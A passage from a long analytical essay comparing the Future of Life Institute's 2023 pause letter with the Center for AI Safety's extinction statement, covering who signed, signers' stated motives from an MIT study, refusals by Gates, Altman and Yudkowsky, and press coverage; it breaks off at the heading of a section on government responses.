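Far more academics signed FLI's pause letter than CAIS's extinction statement. In its FAQ, FLI counted over 1,500 professors among the signatories, about four times as many people as CAIS had on its entire list at the end of May. FLI also counted over 1,800 chief executives, but that figure is harder to interpret because even the founder of a two-person company can be a chief executive. FLI kept updating the FAQ, so neither figure necessarily dates from the first week. The professors got little attention, partly because reporters focused on Musk and the forged signatures.

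Few politicians signed either document. Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, signed the pause letter. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, and Des Browne, a member of Britain's House of Lords, signed CAIS's statement. Ted Lieu, a US congressman, and Gates appear on a later version of CAIS's list. Both of the American businessmen whose signatures had been forged in March therefore later signed CAIS's statement themselves.

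Some absences also drew comment. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, was the only one of the three who did not sign the extinction statement. CAIS noted in its press release that leaders from Meta, his employer, had not signed. Andrew Ng, another pioneer of deep learning, had publicly opposed the pause in March and is also missing from CAIS's list of 31 May. Most of the celebrities who had made the pause letter famous are missing from that list too, including Musk, Harari and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

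To measure the overlap, one can start with sixteen people whom early reports named as signatories of the pause letter. Seven of them were on CAIS's list by 31 May:

- Bengio and Russell
- Mostaque and Leahy
- Tallinn, whom IBKR Campus named when FLI's list stood at 1,125
- the philosopher Huw Price
- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, whom Machine Learning Times' *1,100+ notable signatories just signed an open letter* mentions

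The nine who were not on it are Musk, Wozniak, Harari, Yang, the AI critic Gary Marcus, the philosophers Seth Lazar and James Maclaurin, and the entrepreneurs Evan Sharp and Chris Larsen. Some less famous people also signed both. They include Tegmark, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, and Phillip Isola, Benjamin Rosman and Alessandro Saffiotti, three AI professors who answered Struckman and Kupiec's questions about the pause letter. That makes at least twelve people on both lists, and the true number is almost certainly higher because reporters named only a tiny fraction of FLI's signatories.

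Some people evidently signed both the pause letter and the milder extinction statement, and the demand for a pause attracted others who did not sign the statement. It also put some people off. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* recounts that Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, criticised the pause letter after FLI cited her work in it. Two months later she was on CAIS's list of signatories.

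### What the lists can show about expert opinion

Neither FLI's list of signatories nor CAIS's includes the number of people the organisers asked, so the lists don't show what share agreed to sign. Suppose 160 AI scientists had signed CAIS's statement. The list would look the same whether CAIS had asked 200 AI scientists, of whom 80% agreed, or 2,000, of whom 8% agreed.

This did not matter for one of CAIS's purposes. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The signatures of some 160 AI scientists, several of them among the most cited in the world, are enough to refute that. They do not establish what most AI researchers thought, although a reader who sees Hinton and Bengio at the top can easily assume that they do.

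Anyone could sign FLI's letter, so its total of 30,000 names depended on how many people heard about it as well as on how many agreed with it. Beyond the first few thousand, an official learns very little from extra names about what experts think. A single forged name near the top does more harm than a thousand genuine ones further down can repair, so CAIS was right to be slow, at least about the famous names.

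A missing name is not good evidence of disagreement either. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, asking for an interview or a few written answers, and received 37 contributions. About three-quarters did not take part, even though they had already signed the letter publicly. Many experts who agreed with FLI or CAIS must likewise have left a request to sign unanswered. The students also warned that their sample left out people who had rejected the letter, including those who shared its caution but disliked its solution.

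The absence of LeCun and Ng is easier to interpret because both publicly opposed the pause. Nearly everyone else whose name is missing may have disagreed, had an employer who was nervous about them signing, or not read the email.

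## What signers and refusers said they meant

A signature doesn't show why someone signed. The best evidence on motives comes from Struckman and Kupiec, the MIT students who questioned early signers of the pause letter in April and May 2023. Hardly any of the signers they questioned had expected a pause.

### The MIT study of early signers

The students wrote their paper for a course on applying data science and AI, and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, then added nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because a message from one MIT address to another was sure to arrive. They interviewed 21 of the 37 people who responded. Anyone who didn't have half an hour for an interview could fill in one of two online forms. Every interviewee read and approved the students' account of their views.

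The sample leans towards MIT, where Tegmark is a professor, so some of these people may have signed partly because a colleague asked. Signers with complicated reasons may also have been more eager than others to explain themselves. Most of the dated conversations were between 20 April and 8 May, too early for the extinction statement to have influenced them. But by then it was clear that the laboratories had not paused, so signers may have remembered expecting less from the letter than they did when they signed it.

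On the forms, the students asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether a moratorium was necessary and, separately, whether one would happen. Separating the questions was sensible because someone can badly want a pause and still think it hopeless. The students also asked whether the letter reflected the signer's own thoughts and whether signatories were largely unified. At most 37 people answered, far too few to show how opinion divided among some 30,000 signers.

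### Signing a letter one disagrees with

Some interviewees liked the demand. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought stepping back would be "a particularly wise decision". But none of the signers the students spoke to was very confident that a pause would happen. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause".

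A large majority of them did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter either, according to the students.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, is the extreme case. He signed the letter but told the students that he "disagreed with almost every line". He said that "Doomsday is not upon us" and that he wanted to deal with the dangers already present. He signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. He seems to have cared much more about what his signature would achieve than about whether the text was right.

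Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he expected the main signatories to give the letter public impact. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, an AI professor in South Africa, weighed up the text and signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

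People who signed FLI's letter could therefore support opposite policies. Perilli told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that people should not pursue AI if there were even a 1% chance of it wiping out humanity.

### What the signers hoped to achieve

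The signers wanted to reach three audiences. Reiner had developers in mind and thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed the companies had slowed down, though he admitted nobody could know. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was thinking of government. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," he said. "Regulators will." Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models behave as expected, would have been happy with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

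FLI had hoped for much the same if the laboratories refused to pause. These signers seem to have wanted that fallback from the start, rather than the pause itself.

Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. Others worried about false information, people growing attached to chatbots, criminals cloning voices to fake kidnappings, or a few companies becoming more powerful than most countries. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. He was also one of very few to mention the environment, saying that a machine playing the board game Go for two hours needs 50 kilowatts, while a human player needs an egg sandwich. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well), compared the field unfavourably with civil engineering, where nobody tests a new kind of bridge on the public.

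The signatures on FLI's letter are much better evidence of support for slowing down and regulating AI than of support for a moratorium, which at least Vardi, Baeza-Yates and Perilli did not mean to endorse. Every signer the students heard from thought that the pace of development was wrong, and none would have left AI entirely to the free market. Vardi, Phillip Isola and an anonymous signer raised the idea, with varying confidence, of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. This is surprising from Vardi, whose main concerns were phishing emails and unemployment.

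This did not trouble the students, who praised FLI for making a concrete proposal and thought the concreteness had helped bring such different people together. That may be true of the people who signed, but the sample could not include anyone the proposal had put off.

### Why Gates, Altman and Yudkowsky refused

Rigby (2023) interviewed Gates for Reuters in early April, less than a week after the pause letter became public. Gates said he did not understand who was supposed to stop, whether every country would agree to, "and why to stop". He also thought a pause would be complicated to enforce. Pringle (2023) reported in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’* that Gates saw "huge benefits" in AI and preferred to "identify the tricky areas". In an essay published the day before the date on FLI's letter, he had asked for "rules of the road".

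Somebody who feared extinction could share Gates's doubts about who would stop and whether other countries would join in. FLI's FAQ had partly answered who would stop. But Gates also asked why anyone should stop, which challenges the case for a pause even if everybody complied. The interview was about eight weeks before the extinction statement, so it explains only why he refused to sign the pause letter.

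Altman discussed the letter at an MIT event on 13 April. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023), he agreed with "parts of the thrust" and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release. He complained that the letter lacked technical nuance and that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. He called that claim "sort of silly" and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

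If so, six months without training GPT-4's successor might have made little difference to OpenAI. Altman still did not sign the letter. He may have disliked the precedent of outsiders telling his company when to stop, though he did not put it that way.

Altman came closest to explaining his signature on the extinction statement at a conference on 22 June. In remarks collected in Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, he said that GPT-4 did not pose that kind of risk, but that nobody could be sure about a "GPT-9", and that even a small chance of a very bad outcome "deserves attention". He also wanted certification, outside audits and safety tests for models above a high capability threshold. FLI had asked for auditing and certification too, but Altman disagreed with it about the pause because he did not think it good to stop a technology that might end poverty. He has kept to roughly this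 position. In September 2026, he warned against "doomerism" but called caution "extremely warranted" in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because FLI wanted too little. He wanted a halt with no end date, though he wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and that he respected everyone who had signed. He thought FLI was "understating the seriousness of the situation". FLI had warned about "human-competitive" intelligence, whereas Yudkowsky worried about what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, and he thought the key thresholds there might not be obvious.

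Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter, although he considered it an improvement. Vardi signed it despite disagreeing with nearly all of it. Evidently, Vardi was willing to sign a text whose effects he liked, while Yudkowsky would sign only one that said what he believed. The list of signers does not show which standard each person applied, and a missing name is no easier to interpret. Neither Gates nor Yudkowsky signed FLI's letter, yet they disagreed with each other about a pause far more than either disagreed with FLI.

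### The researchers whom FLI cited

Four researchers objected publicly to FLI citing their work in its footnotes. The dispute concerned two of the twelve works cited: *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had written together, and a work by Dori-Hacohen. Mitchell, who had once overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". She also complained that it ignored harms already under way. Bender called some of its claims "unhinged".

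Yet in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender agreed with one of the letter's main assertions, that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race. On that point she was closer to FLI than some signers were. She objected to longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future and who, in her view, misunderstand how language models work.

Tegmark answered that the critics were reading too much into a footnote. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he told Reuters. He said a citation did not mean that the person endorsed the letter, or that FLI endorsed everything the person thought.

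Tegmark's rule is reasonable, since scholars do cite people they disagree with, but FLI did not clearly meet it. The sentence in question warns of profound risks from systems with "human-competitive intelligence". Dori-Hacohen's paper argued that existing AI could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make them worse. Someone who believes that will probably accept that more capable systems are dangerous too, but FLI used her work to support a warning about powerful new systems, when her point was that much weaker ones were dangerous enough. The parrots paper is an even poorer fit, as its title suggests.

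FLI could have avoided the argument by first showing the researchers the sentence that cited them, or by leaving out the footnote. CAIS's one-sentence statement has no footnotes. Few readers of an open letter check its references, but the people cited do, and in this case they spoke to a reporter.

### Following one person from March to May

Altman, Gates and Dori-Hacohen all rejected the pause letter and signed the extinction statement. Their choices are better evidence than a comparison of the two lists of signers, which contain mostly different people and may differ for that reason alone. Gates's wealth, friends and faith in technology were much the same at the end of May as at the beginning of April, so something about the two requests probably led him to answer them differently. He and Altman had already told reporters their objections to the letter, including the pause, which CAIS left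 out of its statement.

Other things also changed in those nine weeks, so a person's decision to sign only the extinction statement doesn't necessarily show that the shorter text was more persuasive. Hinton did not sign the pause letter but did sign the statement. Meyer pointed out that Hinton had avoided criticising any company while he worked for Google, and he had left by the time the statement came out. He might have refused to sign CAIS's sentence too if it had appeared in March.

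The other signers may have mattered to Dori-Hacohen. She told Reuters that it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a warning about propaganda, given the reported rise in misinformation on Twitter since he had bought it. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for data, which she said had directly affected her lab's work. Musk was not on CAIS's list at the end of May. She could have changed her answer because of the new wording, Musk's absence, or both.

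Altman's two answers could reflect either his stated views or his commercial interests, because a pause would have restricted his company and the extinction statement restricted nobody. By signing the statement, he also said little that was new. He had already told US senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", according to Government Technology's *Sam Altman Calls AI ‘Most Important Step Yet’ for Humans, Tech*.

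The CAIS statement left out the demand for a pause, which had put off Gates and Altman. But the philosopher Seth Lazar, who had signed the pause letter, objected to the statement's claim that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The day after CAIS released it, he helped write a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* In it, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that the world was still in a pandemic, Russia's aggression in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They doubted that extinction from AI was equally pressing.

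These five people's choices are on record because reporters follow them or because they write for the public. Thousands of less famous researchers may have made the same switch in either direction without telling anyone. The cases of Gates and Altman suggest that some people in 2023 would have signed the letter if it hadn't called for a pause, but no one knows how many.

### What it meant to sign one sentence

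The extinction statement has no known counterpart to Struckman and Kupiec's study, so its signers' reasons have to come from the few who volunteered them. Those reasons differ even though the text is short. NonZero Newsletter wrote that Hinton seemed "genuinely haunted by" the threat of extinction. The environmentalist Bill McKibben gave Meyer a reason that had more to do with politics than with AI. He had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

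Schneier did not mean to warn about extinction when he signed the statement. In his post of 1 June, he wrote that the headlines had surprised him. He had taken the statement to describe "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction". He ended the post by telling himself to learn not to sign group statements. CAIS might have anticipated his view from his 2018 book, in which he called fear of AI more a mirror of our own society than a harbinger of the future.

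The preamble helps explain Schneier's mistake. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* reprinted part of it, in which CAIS described the signers as people who take "some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously". Schneier did take them seriously, so he could have agreed with that description while rejecting the first claim in the sentence below it.

Critics had to guess what the other signers believed. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan thought most signers expected runaway AI to be some way off and to require a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee. Schneier quoted this and agreed, but he could speak only for himself. Even a sympathetic reader could be confused. *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, is subtitled "I Don't Get It!", although its writer respected some of the scientists who had signed.

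Still, signatures on the shorter statement were somewhat easier to interpret, since nobody could have signed it to support watermarking. They gave a clearer idea of what worried the signers, but not of whether they would have supported a pause. The MIT interviews show that a signature on FLI's letter often didn't indicate support for a pause either, even though the letter called for one.

When a short statement misleads readers, it may mislead them more than a long letter would. Most people assume that the signers of a long letter disagree with parts of it, so they treat a name like Vardi's as slightly weaker evidence of agreement. They have no reason to do that with a 22-word statement, and anyone who saw Schneier's name under it would have concluded that he feared human extinction. One such mistake among some 375 names matters little, but without interviews, nobody knows whether there were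 others.

FLI and CAIS could easily have asked signers what they believed. Both already had an online form, and the students had shown which questions to put on it. With a 1-to-5 rating for whether a pause was necessary, or a box for the rough chance of extinction, they could have published the answers alongside the signers' names. Some signers, probably including executives with lawyers, would have left the boxes blank.

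## Release dates and press coverage

Most people learned about the pause letter and the extinction statement from news reports. Reporters had a few hours to decide which signer to name first and whether to call a critic. Some also tried to explain why each document appeared when it did, and at least one explanation was probably wrong.

### The two weeks after GPT-4

In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) asked Tegmark what he had been trying to do with the pause letter. Tegmark began by saying that three years earlier, most experts had thought AI with GPT-4's command of language and common knowledge was decades away, "and then GPT-4 gave us that".

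FLI dated its letter eight days after GPT-4's release but may have started work on it before the release, since it had its first signatures weeks before publication. The letter was online by the evening of Tuesday 28 March. A post under Stein-Perlman's name on the Effective Altruism Forum, stamped 04:04 on Wednesday, reproduces the whole text. If the forum uses Greenwich time, that was just after midnight in New York. Kahn's story for Fortune followed at 6:34 that morning.

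The blogger thezvi writes in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that the release came "slightly earlier than intended". The leak therefore probably brought the release forward by hours rather than days, but those hours were enough for the forged signatures to appear.

Reporters noticed the link with GPT-4 immediately. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) called the letter a response to the model. Kelly (2023), in *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*, wrote for CNN that the letter came "just two weeks after" OpenAI's announcement. FLI clearly intended the connection, since the letter asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Tegmark did not tell Albergotti why FLI chose that week.

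The letter seems to have coincided with other AI news that week by chance. The European police agency Europol warned on the Monday that criminals could misuse chatbots, and the British government published a paper on AI regulation on the Wednesday. Reuters mentioned both in its first report on the letter.

Yudkowsky's TIME article also appeared that Wednesday. Within days, according to the forum post *Widening Overton Window Open Thread*, he had been a guest on Lex Fridman's podcast and a Fox News reporter had asked about the danger from AI at a White House press conference. About two months before CAIS released its statement, large audiences were therefore already hearing that AI might kill everyone.

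### The month before the extinction statement

The New York Times reported on 1 May that Hinton had left Google. CAIS released its statement four weeks later, so his departure does little to explain the release date.

In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Biden and Vice President Harris, and Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May. In the week before the statement's release, he and two colleagues published their proposal for an international AI agency. He also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, but withdrew the threat within days. Meyer noted that the chipmaker Nvidia reached a market value of a trillion dollars on 30 May, the day of the release.

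CAIS did not decide when Hinton resigned or when senators held their hearing. It could still have chosen a release date that took advantage of the publicity, but Hendrycks gave a different reason. He told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for Australia's ABC, that CAIS had released the statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", which would have been equally true in April or July.

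CAIS released its statement on the day it had planned, whereas the leak disrupted FLI's launch. Slashdot's *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* preserves an early version of Roose's report, which describes a group of industry leaders "planning to warn on Tuesday". Roose had the text, the number of signatures and an interview with Hendrycks before the release.

### Was the statement timed for the EU-US council?

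The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, where ministers and officials from both sides discuss technology policy, was meeting in Sweden on the day CAIS released its statement. DW reported that the statement "was published to coincide with" the meeting. If so, CAIS had those officials in mind as an audience, although the statement made no specific request.

The evidence for this is thin. DW did not attribute the claim to anyone, and it credited its story to the news agencies AFP, AP and Reuters. Reuters (2023) wrote only that the letter "coincided with" the meeting, meaning that they happened on the same day, while DW's wording implies that the timing was deliberate. Reuters also filed its story from Stockholm, and a reporter in Sweden had an obvious reason to mention a summit there.

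DW could have got the claim from AFP, AP or CAIS itself, but the simplest explanation is that someone rewriting an agency report presented a coincidence as deliberate. There were also practical reasons to choose 30 May, such as that it was the first working day after a long weekend in the United States. Without a statement from CAIS, there isn't enough evidence to cite the council meeting as part of its strategy.

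### The same newsrooms in March and May

Four news organisations covered both documents on or very near the day of release, which allows a rough comparison. In March, all four named Musk in their headlines. The New York Times ran *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023), and the BBC ran *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*. Fortune's headline also named Wozniak. KSL carried the first Reuters report as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*.

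In the May coverage, Altman replaced Musk as the first signer named. Meyer's newsletter and Fortune's news report, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023), both named him in their headlines. Roose and the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* did not, but both named him before anyone else in their articles.

| Report | First signer named | Critics named |
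|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Musk | None in the first two versions |
| Roose in the same paper, May | Altman | None |
| BBC, March | Musk | None at first, then Narayanan |
| BBC, May | Altman | LeCun, Narayanan, Renieris |
| KSL, from Reuters, March | Musk | Björklund |
| Reuters, May | Altman | None |
| Kahn in Fortune, March | Musk | None at first, then Ng, Bender and Narayanan |
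| Meyer in Fortune, May | Altman | Bender |

Most reporters named a rich and famous businessman first, both in March and in May, although the two texts had little in common. Neither organiser had promoted its text this way. The Future of Life Institute invited its newsletter readers to join the call alongside Bengio, Wozniak and Harari, and CAIS put Hinton and Bengio at the top of its list of signatories. DW was unusual in keeping the CAIS order. Organisers who want coverage to lead with scientists may have to leave businessmen off the list.

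Coverage of critics did not change consistently between March and May. Reuters quoted one critic in March, the AI researcher Johanna Björklund of Umeå University in Sweden, who thought the letter was "meant to raise hype" and saw no need to "pull the handbrake". It quoted none in May. Roose gave the sceptics a short paragraph without naming any. The BBC gave critics more prominence in May than in March. An archived comparison of the BBC page shows that the first two versions of its March story, about two hours apart, had no critic. A later version added the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who accused FLI of focusing on speculative risks. The BBC's May report included the sentence "But others say the fears are overblown" before the first signer's name.

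That version of the May report may not be the first, because it includes the British prime minister's reaction. Still, the BBC could find critics more easily in May. It quoted a remark Narayanan had made to the BBC before CAIS released the statement. The other critics it named were LeCun and Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Anyone who warned about AI in May faced critics whom reporters had already found in March, so the extra criticism in the BBC report is poor evidence that the shorter text provoked more criticism.

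Kahn also updated his story during the day on 29 March, adding criticism from Ng, Bender and Narayanan. The first version had no outside criticism. Many readers of the first reports on the pause letter would have seen the warning without the objections.

### How the pause letter became a story about Musk

Because their headlines named Musk, reporters explained his links to AI and to FLI. Kahn wrote that Musk had helped found OpenAI, become its biggest initial donor and left its board in 2018. The BBC mentioned his critical tweets about the company and the AI in Tesla's cars. Kelly called FLI "a nonprofit backed by Musk", and Reuters overstated the share of FLI's funding that came from his foundation. By 31 March, Reuters was calling the letter a "Musk-backed campaign" in a headline.

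Some of this suspicion was fair, since Musk had commercial reasons to want OpenAI to stop. It grew after reports that he was backing a ChatGPT rival called TruthGPT. The Los Angeles Times recalled those reports in its story about the extinction statement. But Musk's interests didn't explain why Bengio or Russell had signed. Reuters and the BBC mentioned Russell, and the BBC later quoted him on disinformation, lost jobs and cheating by students, but few people would have remembered the letter as his.

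The demand also led reporters to cover whether a pause was feasible. Kahn noted in the first version of his story that the letter did not define a model's power or explain how anyone would verify a halt. Ng then objected that there was no realistic way to carry out a moratorium without governments, and that having them stop technologies they don't understand would be "awful innovation policy". Marcus, who had signed the letter, acknowledged to The New York Times that the signers might struggle to win over companies and researchers.

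Because FLI had asked named actors to do something, reporters could also ask them to respond. The BBC asked OpenAI whether it backed the call. Reuters reported that Altman had not signed, citing an FLI spokesman. Anthropic told Kahn it was helpful that people were debating safety, but did not say whether it would pause.

The letter's time limit also gave reporters a date to follow up. Albergotti's interview with Tegmark appeared six months after the letter, and he opened one question with "Obviously, there wasn't a pause." Tegmark replied that he had never expected an immediate one. He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and by that standard he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". He was probably telling the truth, even though he had an obvious reason to redefine success afterward. The signers whom the MIT students interviewed in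 April and May had not expected a pause either.

Coverage of CAIS's extinction statement also mentioned FLI's failure to get its pause. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted, only two months after the letter, that the moratorium had "yet to be implemented". The same could not be said of the extinction statement, which called for no specific measure.

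### Executives warning about their own product

The CAIS statement made no policy demand, but some reporters added one. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), an NPR report, began by saying that, according to the experts, it was "time to impose limits" on AI, though the statement didn't say this. Leahy, who signed both documents, told Vincent that regulators now had an "explicit statement" from people in the industry that they wanted to be regulated. Some executives had asked for regulation, but not in the statement. A listener could easily have concluded that the signers had agreed on a policy.

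Most reporters focused on the signers' jobs. Roose observed that industry leaders were, unusually, warning about a technology they were "furiously racing to build" before their competitors. Vincent wrote that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". PC Gamer joked about the situation in a headline that began *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had offered the press a different comparison. Its release quoted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and Hendrycks called for the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. This comparison would have presented the signers as scientists worried about where their field was heading, but Roose, Reuters and the BBC all left Oppenheimer out of their coverage.

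The image of executives frightened of their own product has lasted. A later opinion piece, Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, opens with the 2023 statement and argues that executives should not be baffled when the public believes them. The image made the warning memorable, but it also raised the question of why they didn't stop. FLI had at least offered competitive pressure as an explanation, which its joint pause was meant to relieve.

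### Was it marketing, or a bid to write the rules?

Critics suspected that the executives were marketing their products, since warning that a technology is dangerously powerful also tells customers and investors that it is powerful. Critics also suspected an attempt at regulatory capture. Strict rules may benefit a large company, especially if it helps to write them, because it can afford lawyers and licences that a small rival cannot.

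The Los Angeles Times covered both the letter and the statement. Its columnist Brian Merchant had written in March that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy". The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The paper compared this to the way social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and then took part in the discussions when lawmakers wrote it. CAIS did not immediately answer the paper's question about its funders.

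Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) cited the journalist Natasha Lomas, who noted that the extinction statement's signers had not called for a pause, which would have risked freezing OpenAI's lead, and were instead lobbying policymakers to focus on reducing risk. The article also quoted Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who dismissed the statement as "a 'look at me' by software people".

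Lomas found it suspicious that the CAIS statement did not demand a pause, but critics had already accused FLI's signers of self-interest for demanding one. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis argued that stopping work beyond GPT-4 would mainly hurt OpenAI and give other companies, including some that employed signers, time to catch up. Narayanan suspected that the pause letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate, and Bender thought it fed the hype about AI. CAIS and FLI thus both faced the charge of self-interest, though only FLI had demanded a pause, because a list of signers that includes executives will nearly always include someone who stands to gain from whatever the text says.

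Altman's actions that month give the capture theory some support. He favoured government licences for makers of the largest models, and he attacked the EU's law as over-regulation. He may have wanted rules that suited his company, but he may also have sincerely thought that licences were useful and the European law was badly designed, so his actions don't settle whether the theory is right.

In reply, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most executives of the largest technology companies play down or dismiss the risk of extinction, while the warnings come from the heads of specialised AI companies, who are therefore probably sincere. Meta fits this account well, because nobody in its leadership signed and LeCun mocked the prophecies of doom. Microsoft fits less well, because two of its senior executives signed. The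 argument counters the idea of a conspiracy by the whole industry, but it is much weaker against the narrower suspicion that OpenAI or Anthropic, whose value depends almost entirely on AI, profits from seeming uniquely powerful and responsible.

Marketing can explain only some of the signatures on the extinction statement. Hinton no longer worked for Google, Bengio was a professor, and most of the people on CAIS's list had no AI product to sell. The suspicion of marketing was prominent partly because reporters had named Altman first. His motives affect how much his opinion should count as evidence, but not whether AI could cause human extinction.

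In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute responded to accusations of hype by saying that AI was already competitive with people at many tasks and that the institute knew of no natural barrier to further progress. It also acknowledged, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

Debate about AI extinction risk continued after both documents were released. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported on a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The post came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a blunder or "fear marketing". Axios countered that influential figures in AI had been saying similar things for years. Hubinger had also written that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence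 under human control, which would be an odd thing to say to attract investors.

### What a count of 5,846 articles can show

The BBC wrote on 30 May that coverage of AI's supposed existential threat had "snowballed" since the pause letter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) contains the data that come closest to testing this. The study covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India. It excludes sites that require a subscription, such as The New York Times. Björklund is almost certainly the same researcher who criticised FLI's letter to Reuters.

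The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, and the researchers split them at the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In their abstract they report a tenfold rise in media attention, but by their own figures the monthly average rose a little over sixfold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

They then used software to label the "semantic frames" in 49,120 sentences about AI. A semantic frame is the type of situation a word calls to mind. The word "warn", for example, calls to mind a speaker and something to warn about. The software found 37 warning frames in the first six months and 845 in the second. It also found far more frames of every kind in the second period, so the share that were warnings only tripled.

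Two members of the research team also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, though the share describing vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, appeared in about 1.9% of articles in both periods, so reporters wrote far more about it only because they wrote far more about AI.

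These findings do not separate either document from other AI news. The extinction statement came out the day before the data end, so at most two days of its coverage could be in the sample. The pause letter was public for about nine of the last 26 weeks, but the researchers pooled all 26, so they counted headlines about Musk's warning together with stories about students cheating with ChatGPT in January, the release of GPT-4, Hinton's resignation and Altman's testimony. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, and did not claim to have established what caused any of the changes.

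A later study covers a longer period but is no better at separating the letter from the statement. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 harms of AI from 16,312 articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted the harms into six categories. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones, even though the sample covers the release of both documents and well over a year afterward.

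To measure how either text affected news coverage, researchers would need daily counts of articles on extinction and on a pause, starting some weeks before each release. A jump on 29 March would also include coverage of Yudkowsky's article, though a separate count of stories that mention FLI would help distinguish the letter's coverage. The counts for the CAIS statement would have to continue well into June.

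## What governments and international bodies said and did

Governments publish transcripts, speeches and draft laws, so anyone can look up how officials responded to the pause letter and the extinction statement. It is harder to work out what either text caused, because by the summer of 2023 a minister could have had many reasons to bring up AI.

This section counts only officials who named one of the texts or plainly referred to it. Their responses fall into three grades: passing remarks, citations in official documents or prepared speeches, and actions that the officials themselves attributed to the text. Each text drew a few responses of the first two grades. Neither has a clear case of the third, although one California legislator tried to take such an action.

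### Replies to the pause letter

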